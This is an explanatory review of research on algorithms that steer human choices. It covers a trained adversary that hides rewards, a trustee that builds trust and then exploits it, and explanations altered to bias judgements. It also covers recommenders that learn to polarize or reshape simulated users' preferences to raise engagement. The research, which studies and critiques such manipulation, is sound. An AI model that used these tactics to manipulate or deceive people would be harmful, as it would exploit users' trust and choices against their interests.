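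Evidence from elsewhere suggests that unwanted viewing is common. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied an American app that sells a drama in 80 one-minute episodes. Viewers unlock episodes with tokens, which they can buy in small or large packages. Buying several small packages costs more than buying one large one, so people who buy small ones repeatedly have probably watched more than they planned. Bao estimates that paying viewers intended to watch for 28 minutes on average and watched for 51. Some may have started with a small package because they weren't sure they would like the drama. But Bao also finds overspending in a more cautious estimate that accounts for this uncertainty, among people who were still buying the smallest package between episodes 40 and 70.

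Bao's explanation is that temptation outlasts a one-minute episode, so each new episode renews it before it fades. How long the temptation lasts is uncertain. The 2025 version of the paper gives an average of 6.6 minutes, and the later abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) gives 11.2.

People don't regret all heavy use, though. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. People presumably want the rest. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports mixed results from an experiment on Douyin. People paid to switch off personalised recommendations for four weeks used the app less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. But people paid to give up the app altogether reported worse mental health.

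Regret is more likely in the sleep-reminder case because many people watching at 3 a.m. have to get up in the morning. But the study measured use, not sleep or satisfaction, so we don't know how many of them regretted staying up. The platform could have asked users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed up, or let them set a bedtime in advance and counted how often they overran it. The Hamilton Project says a key challenge for policymakers is distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones, and the same problem arises under European rules on addictive design. Neither reading requires an algorithm with an incentive to change what people want, a possibility that researchers have explored mainly in simulations.

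### Interventions as training data

A platform that changes what people see or do also changes the data from which its algorithms learn, and the result can be hard to predict. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) describes an experiment run with the moderators of a Reddit forum with more than 14 million subscribers. In randomly chosen discussions of articles from unreliable news sites, a message encouraged readers to check the facts and post links to evidence. Matias expected this to attract more comments and push the articles up Reddit's rankings. Instead, the articles fell by as many as 25 places on average, enough to drop off the front page.

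In that case the side effect was welcome, but the evidence for it is limited. Matias's preregistered analysis was inconclusive, and the fall appeared only in a later analysis that allowed for articles competing in the same ranking. Reddit's algorithm probably didn't learn anything. According to code the company had published, it ranked articles by votes and age, and the messages lowered the votes.

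Where an algorithm does learn, its training data can also carry an intervention's effects into the control group. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined a test in which a large recommender promoted recent content in some countries only. People in the other countries also watched more of it if their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if both groups' recommendations came from shared data. In the sleep-reminder experiment, such spillover would have made the measured effect too small.

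Shared data can even make the worse of two algorithms win an A/B test. Suppose one algorithm always shows the video with the best record so far, while the other sometimes tries new ones. On its own, the first can get stuck on a mediocre video. In a test with shared data, it learns from the second algorithm's discoveries without having to show its own users the videos that fail, so it comes out ahead. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this can happen with simple bandits. They suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users and checking whether overall results get worse, a sign that the test picked the wrong algorithm.

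A platform that runs a campaign to reduce use should keep measuring after the campaign ends, because the algorithm may continue to apply what it learned. The platform could also keep people's responses to the campaign out of the training data, or change the algorithm's objective. Douyin's notification system, for example, is penalized when people switch notifications off. A similar penalty for viewing after 1 a.m. would have weakened the recommender's incentive to use responses to a bedtime reminder to make the feed more absorbing.

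## Laboratory experiments in which algorithms learn to bias human choices

Outsiders could only infer what the video platform's recommender had learned from the bedtime reminders. In a laboratory, researchers can build the algorithm, set its objective and study its behaviour step by step. Several teams have used a game in which two options are assigned the same number of rewards, so the algorithm can favour one only through the timing of those rewards. Under the most effective algorithms, people chose the favoured option about 70% of the time.

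### Two options with equal rewards

In the game, a player picks between two options 100 times, such as a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. Before each pick, an algorithm assigns a reward of one cent to the left option, the right one, both or neither. After picking, the player learns whether she won the reward, but not whether the other option would have won. She tries to collect as many cents as possible, while the algorithm's objective is to maximize the number of times she picks one option, the target.

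Dan and Loewenstein, who devised this version of the game, require exactly 25 rewards on each side, so the algorithm can't steer players simply by putting every reward on the target. If the rewards fell at random, every pick would have the same one-in-four chance of a reward, and players would have no reason to prefer either side. An even split of choices is therefore the neutral baseline, and the algorithm can move players away from it only by choosing when each reward appears.

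That still leaves about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules. A simple one relies on the power of first impressions, with the target's rewards at the beginning and the other side's at the end. Dan and Loewenstein tried it in simulation on Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards. Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q* of what each option pays. After trying an option and getting a result *r* (1 for a reward, 0 for none), it changes that option's estimate to

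*Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*),

where *α* sets the speed of learning. It then picks the option with the higher estimate more often. With *α* at 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward and falls to 0.4 after a miss. The estimate for the other option stays where it was, so a reward that the player doesn't find has no effect on her later choices.

The first-impressions schedule led the simulated learner to pick the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimized for Q-learning reached 64%, and one that also reacted to each pick reached 70%. But people might not behave like Q-learning, so an algorithm meant to steer them needs a better model of how they choose.

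### Training on an imitation of people

Reinforcement learning usually needs far more practice games than researchers could run with human players. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got round this by letting their algorithm practise on an imitation:

1. They trained a neural network on games that 484 people had played when no algorithm was reacting to their choices. From a player's earlier picks and results, the network learned to predict her next pick.
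2. They trained a second network, which they call the adversary, by reinforcement learning against the first. In each round it chose where to put rewards, and it scored a point whenever the imitation player picked the target. The program enforced the limit of 25 rewards per side.
3. They tested the trained adversary on 157 new people, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The imitation network followed each game and passed the adversary a summary of the player's history.

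The new players picked the target 70% of the time on average, and a difference that large from 50% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The adversary had done better against the imitation, at 76.4%, probably in part because it exploited flaws in the imitation that people don't share. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may also have differed. They warn more generally that an adversary can push a game into situations the original players never faced, where the imitation's predictions are poor.

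The machine's policy was fixed before the test began, so it reacted to each player's picks but did not learn from them. A news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency that employed Dezfouli, could give the impression that the machine learned during play, because it describes the machine as gaining insights from participants' responses and then targeting their vulnerabilities. A company with enough old records could likewise train a policy on them before any user encountered it, much as LinkedIn trained its notification system on past data.

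### How the adversary hid rewards

Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the adversary's tactics by examining simulated games between it and the model that imitated human players. In one game, the adversary first assigned a run of rewards to the target option. Once the simulated player was choosing that option consistently, the adversary began to "burn" the other option's rewards by assigning them to rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it.

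Suppose a player has a 90% chance of picking the target next. A reward on the other side then has only a 10% chance of being found. If the adversary could place all 25 of the other side's rewards at such moments, the player would find two or three of them on average, even though both sides had the same number of rewards, as the rules require.

After the opening run, the adversary also rewarded the target less often, because an occasional win was enough to keep the player there and left more rewards for later. When the player chose the other side, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to try the other side once, find nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other side just after each of these visits, when the player had already left.

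A player who meets this policy has fairly good reasons to prefer the target, because it has rewarded her more often than the other side when she has chosen it. She mistakenly treats those results as a fair sample, but the algorithm decides when the other side offers a reward. Nothing on her screen reveals this, although an investigator with logs of the uncollected rewards could look for the pattern.

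### Did it learn something specific to people?

The adversary might simply have found a schedule that works on anything that learns from rewards. To examine this, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against an imitation of Q-learning, then swapped the opponents. The table gives the share of target picks in simulated games:

| Adversary trained against | Playing the imitation of people | Playing the imitation of Q-learning |
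|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Imitation of Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage when it played against the other's opponent. The one built for people fell from 26 points above an even split to 5, so its tactics must have depended on differences between the imitation of people and Q-learning. Since the same adversary worked on 157 real players, people probably differ from Q-learning in at least some of the same ways.

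The two adversaries played differently. The one trained on Q-learning gave the target only a few rewards in the first half of the game and the other side none, which was enough to keep the learner on the target 70 to 80% of the time. Towards the end, it used up the other side's rewards and gave the target more rewards to cancel their effect. The adversary for people started using up rewards much sooner and adjusted to habits such as alternating between sides.

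The swap is weaker evidence than a test on real people would be. According to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, both swapped games used imitation networks, so no one tried the Q-learning adversary on real people. The Q-learning programs also shared one set of parameters, and the adversary for people might have done better against a program that learned faster or explored more. The results are good evidence that the adversary was tailored to its opponent, but they don't show which features of human choice it relied on or whether another group of people would share them.

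### Mistakes and misplaced trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other games. The first measures self-control. A player sees 350 symbols and has to press the space bar for the common kind, but not for the rare kind. The common kind makes up 90% of the symbols. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. Unlike in the reward game, it received no information about the individual player.

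Players made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary ordered the symbols and 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It did not put them all there, perhaps because players would then have needed to stay alert for only a short time.

Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that an increase of 2.2 errors is modest, but the adversary could change only the order of the trials. A bigger concern is that they collected the random-order data first, to train the model that imitated players, and recruited the 139 players for the adversary's order afterwards. Some of the difference could reflect who signed up. They also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors from both groups, which would hide part of the effect if the adversary's order pushed some players to that limit.

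The second game is about trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor gets 20 units and decides how many to hand to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee chooses how much of the tripled sum to return. If the investor hands over *x*, she keeps 20 − *x*, the trustee receives 3*x*, and together they have 20 + 2*x*. Both can therefore gain from a large investment if the trustee returns enough.

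In the trust game, the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee whose repayments were random, and found that they generally invested more after a generous repayment. They then trained two versions of the adversary on a model that imitated these people. One learned to maximize its own total earnings, while the other was penalized at the end of the game for any gap between its total and the investor's.

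The profit-seeking version repaid generously at first. When an investor risked little in the early rounds, it sometimes returned as much as 75% of the tripled sum to induce her to risk more. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair version.

The fair version, which played against 155 people, ended with a smaller earnings gap between the two players than the other versions. It also began by building trust, because the players can't earn equal amounts if the investor invests too little. If she invests *x* units and *x* is less than 5, the trustee receives 3*x*, which is less than the 20 − *x* she has left, so she is ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. If she invests 10, the trustee can return a third of the 30 it receives, leaving each with 20, and if she invests all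 20, it can return half of the 60, leaving each with 30.

Of the three games, the one with the profit-seeking trustee comes closest to learned exploitation. The trustee learned its policy in training, the policy relied on a predictable human response, and every unit the trustee kept was one the investor did not get back. Investing more in someone who has repaid you well is sensible with most partners, but it fails here because the trustee was generous only to attract larger investments, as a selfish human trustee might also be.

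### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned its tactics through training, but people have also tried to devise tactics for the reward game themselves. In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition to compare quantitative models of choice with psychological intuition. Teams could submit a static schedule, which fixes all the rewards in advance, or a dynamic one, a program that reacts to the player's picks. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom was given only one entry. They assigned more players to the entries that were doing well to measure their performance more precisely.

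Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the quantitative approach was the most successful in their task. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) attributes the most effective schedule to CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), a model Ori Plonsky designed with Ido Erev. CATIE combines these tendencies to predict what a player will do next. Its schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

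However, an entry that its designers had built on intuition scored highest in the competition. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their dynamic program, RaCaS, drew players to the target 69.8% of the time and beat every other entry, static or dynamic. The claim for CATIE therefore probably applies only to the static schedules, which the rules treated as a separate contest.

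Even there, the lead over intuition seems to have been small. The leading static schedule reached about 65%, judging by the margins by which RaCaS beat it. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, its best static schedule reached roughly 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner. That schedule clustered the target's rewards early and hid or delayed the others. On these figures, a careful guess about psychology did almost as well as choice engineering, which Hebrew University compares to using mathematical models to build bridges.

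Using the wrong quantitative model can also make results worse. When Dan and Loewenstein ran a static schedule optimized for CATIE on simulated Q-learners, it reached only 53%, less than the simple first-impressions schedule.

### RaCaS and the pull of a pattern

Two doctoral students in computational neuroscience, Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, designed RaCaS. While they were trying out static schedules on colleagues, people kept remarking that they had "figured out the logic" of the rewards. The students suspected that this feeling was attractive in itself and built a program to supply it. RaCaS stands for "regularity as carrot and stick", and it works like this:

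1. At first, every second click on the target pays, as long as the player stays there.
2. The interval then grows. Every third click pays from round 12, every fourth from round 26 and every fifth from round 41. In the last 40 rounds, it shortens again.
3. If the player tries the other side, the pattern stops. It starts again only after she has recommitted to the target.
4. If she goes ten clicks without a reward, the program switches to an easier version.
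5. The other side's rewards mostly fall in the same rounds as the target's, when a player who has understood the pattern expects to win on the target. Any left over come at the end.

The fifth rule hides rewards even better than guessing the player's next pick does. A player who has worked out that every fourth click is rewarded will be most reluctant to leave the target on the fourth click, when the other side also has a reward. She clicks the target, wins, and takes the win as confirmation that she was right.

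The team entered two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2% across 262 players in total. The bias towards the target grew during most of the session. The average player found about three-quarters of her rewards on the target side, so the other side looked worse whenever she tried it. Not everyone responded, though. The reported effect size implies that a player one standard deviation below the average picked the target only about 53% of the time.

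Following the pattern also cost players a little money. A player who always picks the same side earns exactly 25 cents under any schedule, and one who clicks at random can expect about the same. RaCaS players, who were trying to maximize their winnings, averaged just over 25 cents, about what they would have earned by ignoring the feedback. Those who chose the target 40 to 60% of the time averaged 28 cents, and the rest averaged 24.6. Under the other entries, the same two groups averaged 30.6 and 28.6 cents.

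Shani-Narkiss and colleagues see the result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake. The result is consistent with that idea, but RaCaS also hid the other side's rewards very effectively, so a player who cared only about money would also have favored the target. Comparing RaCaS with a version that hides the same number of rewards but pays out on the target at irregular intervals could separate the two explanations. The researchers accept that they can't say whether predictability, a sense of control or something else attracted people. They didn't ask players how much control they felt or whether they could describe the pattern.

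RaCaS adapts to each player but doesn't learn. People wrote all its rules, including the ones that punish exploring. It did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary, and the small gap between 69.8% and 70% isn't meaningful because the two faced different players. Training can find such tactics without a theory of what attracts people. The same training procedure also worked on three quite different games, whereas RaCaS was made for one.

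### Decisions closer to ordinary life

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied a similar method to more realistic judgements. Participants decided, for instance, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. An AI model gave them a recommendation and explained it with scores for how much each fact, such as age or occupation, counted for or against it.

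Li and Yin trained a small neural network on the answers of 42 to 80 people per task to predict what someone would decide after seeing a given explanation. They then adjusted the scores in the explanation, step by step, until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They kept the recommendation the same, and the scores still had to add up in its favour. They didn't need reinforcement learning because one decision didn't affect the next.

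In one set of experiments, Li and Yin used altered explanations to try to make people biased. The explanations pushed them to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women less, or that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the other two tasks, people had to spot political bias or toxic language in short texts. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing how often people wrongly said yes, and how often they wrongly said no, for each group. This gave eight comparisons with the standard explanations across the four tasks. Three showed a statistically significant increase in unfairness, and a fourth came close. Their claim that such explanations easily influence people is therefore too strong for this half of the study.

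In the other set, Li and Yin used the same method to help people make better decisions. They estimated the best decision by combining people's independent judgements with the AI model's, then altered the explanations to lead people towards it. Accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic language task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

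Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, whichever way the alterations pushed them. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. They may be right, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. The survey also asked participants to rate qualities such as usefulness and trust, not whether anything looked suspicious.

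Other researchers have trained algorithms to steer groups towards cooperation. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) built a "social planner" that recommends making or breaking links between players in a cooperation game. By the end, 77.7% of choices in its groups were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links never changed. The planner learned to be conciliatory towards uncooperative players, whereas earlier strategies had separated them from the rest. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) followed Dezfouli and colleagues' procedure more closely. They trained networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to find a way of sharing out a common resource that maximized the players' combined earnings. As with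 the two trustees, whether people gained from the steering depended on the algorithm's objective.

### From a hundred clicks to a platform

In the competition, players received 40 cents for taking part and could win at most another 50. Paying careful attention might have earned them three or four cents more. With so little at stake, players may well click without thinking, whereas an Uber driver choosing where to spend Saturday night has good reason to think. Most players in the reward game also had no information beyond their own results, while a driver can look around or ask a colleague.

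The game also gave players only two options and no way to leave except by abandoning the task. Real users can close the app, and Twitter and LinkedIn had to allow for people who grew tired of their notifications. An adversary scored only on the next hundred picks is not penalized for driving people away. A third option with a small guaranteed payment would have shown whether players who became suspicious wanted to get out.

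Shani-Narkiss and colleagues mention a meta-analysis which found that nudges have an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correction for publication bias. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16. The difference is probably due more to the setting than to the power of algorithms, because nudges in ordinary life compete with habits, needs and prices, while nothing else in the game gave players a reason to prefer either side. The researchers call 69.8% a lower bound on what RaCaS could achieve, since they chose many of its settings arbitrarily. That may hold for this game, but they accept that the program could be less effective elsewhere.

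In other respects, steering was harder in the laboratory than it is on a platform. The algorithms had to reward both options equally, and they had only one short session with each participant and no earlier data on them. A platform can offer a larger reward for the option it favors, and it may have years of records on each user.

It is also unclear how long the effect would last. The players had only a hundred clicks in which to figure out their opponent, and they did not know they had one. Uber drivers have had years to learn and can warn one another. An experiment could bring the same players back for several weeks, let some of them discuss the game with each other, and tell others that an algorithm was deciding where the rewards went. If the preference for the target faded only among the players who were told, that would suggest that a warning helps people resist more than experience does.

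## Simulated recommender systems that learn to change users' preferences

The adversary in the reward game biased people's choices for a hundred clicks. A recommender may serve the same person for years, which could be long enough to change what she likes. If people's tastes respond to what they see, a system that earns rewards over many steps can raise its score by finding content that suits its users or by making them easier to satisfy. Most of the evidence that learning systems make users easier to satisfy comes from simulations, whose designers also decided how easily the users' tastes would change.

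### Why changing tastes can pay

Suppose a video app makes two recommendations to a viewer, and its objective is the number of clicks. She clicks on cooking videos 50% of the time and on conspiracy videos 30% of the time. Cooking videos leave her tastes as they are, but once the app has shown her one conspiracy video, she clicks on the next one 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

| First recommendation | Second recommendation | Expected clicks |
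|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cooking | Conspiracy | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Conspiracy | Cooking | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Conspiracy | Conspiracy | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A myopic system, which maximizes only the next click, recommends cooking both times, and the viewer's tastes stay the same. A system that maximizes total clicks recommends conspiracy videos both times, because it loses 0.2 clicks on the first recommendation and gains 0.3 on the second.

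Over a longer horizon, smaller shifts become worthwhile. With two recommendations, the conspiracy videos get more clicks in total only if the later click rate is above 70%. With ten, they do if 0.3 + 9*p* > 5, where *p* is the later click rate, so a rate above about 52% is enough.

Some tastes may be easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, points out that a platform may have more content for them, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

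### Reading the incentive off a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw such situations as causal influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021). One node represents the system's decision, another represents its score, and the rest represent the other relevant variables. Each arrow represents a direct causal effect. For a recommender, arrows run from the posts it shows to the user's clicks and opinions, and from those opinions to the clicks.

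They prove that the diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if, and only if, a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the score. The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, but no arrow reaches them from the decision because the system can't change the past. The rule also excludes side effects that don't affect the score. For example, the posts might keep her awake, but if sleep had no effect on clicks, the system would gain nothing from that.

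The rule doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. If one conspiracy video raised the viewer's later click rate to 60% instead of 80%, the diagram would have the same arrows, but the conspiracy route would yield only 0.9 clicks and the system would keep recommending cooking videos. The person drawing the diagram also has to know which arrows belong in it.

### A recommender that polarizes simulated users

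In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) apply these diagrams to news and social media, and argue that the diagram must include interests that the platform can't observe. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics, because she cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. Hidden interests therefore affect clicks, and recommendations may affect those interests, which completes the path from recommendations through interests to clicks.

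Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's changing a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. A path in the diagram means only that a system could learn to do this. To define when a policy does so, they compare it with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first policy exploits tampering. A platform can't run this comparison on real users because it can't hold their preferences fixed.

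In their simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. One of the five kinds of user, "strong left", starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever a left- or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on her own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 75%. This rule simplifies findings by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

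The recommender used a version of Q-learning that counts later clicks almost as much as the next one. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The rule doesn't apply to centrists, and the recommender gave them what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with kinds of user that were not in the training set.

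Some arithmetic shows why this increases clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the strong left user. If each right-wing post raised her click rate for left-wing posts by 10% (an invented figure), seven of them would get only 0.7 clicks but would lift that rate to the 75% maximum. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

A much cruder policy earned similar rewards in the simulation. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender could do well without tampering, yet training repeatedly produced it. However, about three of the crude policy's ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so it polarizes users too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender would lose by never polarizing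 anyone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, unlike the large neural networks that companies use. Their result therefore shows what the best policy looks like in a small artificial world, but a commercial system might never learn an equivalent one.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

A platform has no written rule for how its users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues propose learning one from past records before a new recommender goes live:

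1. Train a neural network on what users saw and what they chose. From a user's history, the network estimates her current preferences, and a formula for how people choose turns these into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions fit the records.
2. Let the new recommender pick items for a simulated user, draw her choice from the network's prediction, add it to her history, and repeat.
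3. Compare the preferences she ends up with to "safe" ones that the designers are willing to trust.

They suggest two safe standards: the preferences the user started with, and the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They acknowledge that both are crude. The first treats all change as suspect, even though people change their minds for good reasons, and the second relies on a random feed, which is only a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

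The penalized recommender's objective adds up three valuations of the items a user chooses, based on her current preferences, her initial ones and the natural ones. A recommender that turned a jazz fan into a heavy metal fan would do well on the first and badly on the second. The table gives the results for simulated users:

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
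|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but with items that the users would originally have considered worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Even the ordinary myopic system achieved more engagement than that. The penalized system's high sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the system was trained to maximize that sum.

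These figures come from training and scoring the recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained the penalized recommender on their neural network's imitation of the users, it did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52. The network was less reliable for detecting harmful recommenders. It estimated the value of the unpenalized recommender's items under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09, though it still ranked the penalized recommender higher overall. A platform could probably use such a model to tell which of two recommenders is worse, but might not notice that both are bad.

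### Why myopic training may not be enough

The incentive to change users' preferences comes from counting later clicks, so a company might try to avoid it by training the system only for the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this can fail. A learner whose training ignores the future may not act on an incentive that exists in its situation, but a change in the training set-up can lead it to do so, even if the objective stays the same.

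They tested this with a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner inclined to cooperate probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it often receives the extra point when the learners are compared. Cooperation often spread when populations were large and comparisons were frequent. Even without these comparisons, Q-learning set to ignore the future cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because its present and past moves were correlated.

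A company that tests several myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most active users could end up selecting one that changes people, even though it trained none of them to look ahead. This is an extrapolation, since Krueger and colleagues studied only automated selection.

They also simulated a news site whose users become more interested in any topic they see and visit more often if they like the top article. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate but changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The mix of users also changed, and usually only one type remained within a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore look more accurate because it has lost the users whose clicks were hard to predict.

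Myopic systems can also shift preferences without any incentive to do so. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the reinforcement learning one, but less far. This doesn't happen in the cooking example because we assumed that cooking videos don't affect tastes. If each video made the viewer fonder of cooking, a myopic system would narrow her interests just by matching them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes such feedback loops in ordinary recommenders, which learn from clicks on content they selected. Luo, Yao and Zhang explain the lasting effect of the bedtime reminders in a similar way.

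### Users who were built to change

All three teams designed simulated users whose preferences would change. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift happens "by construction", and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule themselves. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable when they had certain preferences, so that shifting users toward those preferences would raise the system's score, and say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive. The simulations therefore support only the claim that a system may learn to shift people's tastes if those tastes can shift in ways that raise its score and the training method can discover how.

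Different assumptions about users lead to different results. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to protect their tastes. Under one strategy, a user's consumption falls to zero if the content is too far from her original opinions. In a companion paper, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who consume less can keep their opinions within a chosen distance of where they began, and the platform earns least from them. A far-sighted recommender would gain less from trying to change these users' opinions, but their resistance is an assumption, as is the pliability of users in the other simulations.

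*SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate users. After being shown only action and horror films, 50 simulated users tended to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages. The language models may have been reproducing the idea, learned from human writing, that familiarity breeds liking, so this isn't direct evidence about people.

### What experiments on real feeds add

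Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, provide better evidence that feeds can change people. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made users' views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching also made them more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7%, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed).

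Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people go on following the accounts they found through it. That would help explain why a large 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no change in political attitudes. But people who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently from those who keep the default. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, switching the algorithm on or off did not measurably change party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

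Short exposure to a recommender seems to have less effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments in which they manipulated video recommendations for nearly 9,000 people to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics of YouTube describe. The recommendations had limited effects on polarization. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments can't rule out an effect that builds up over months.

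The result from X is the closest real-world evidence of a preference shift, because people who choose whom to follow are choosing what to see. But it doesn't show that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because changing people's views would help it meet its objective later. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. A system that favoured popular posts and ignored later effects might have changed users' views in the same way.

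### Whether deployed recommenders look far ahead

De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendations as promising but largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. The notification systems at Facebook and LinkedIn are exceptions, and there are some other large ones.

*RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. Reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a policy that considered only the next step. Because the system looks ahead only within a single session, it has more scope to exploit a user's current mood than to change their long-term preferences.

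In late 2024, Kuaishou tested a system with a longer horizon on the short-video feed for 20% of users. It was designed to maximize the lifelong value of the relationship between each user and each creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, and describes these gains as highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

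Companies can also pursue later results by having a recommender predict them. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest of a recommender that predicts whether people will return to the items they save, either the same day or within a week. Each group had about 12 million users, and clicks on such items rose by 0.95 to 1.42%.

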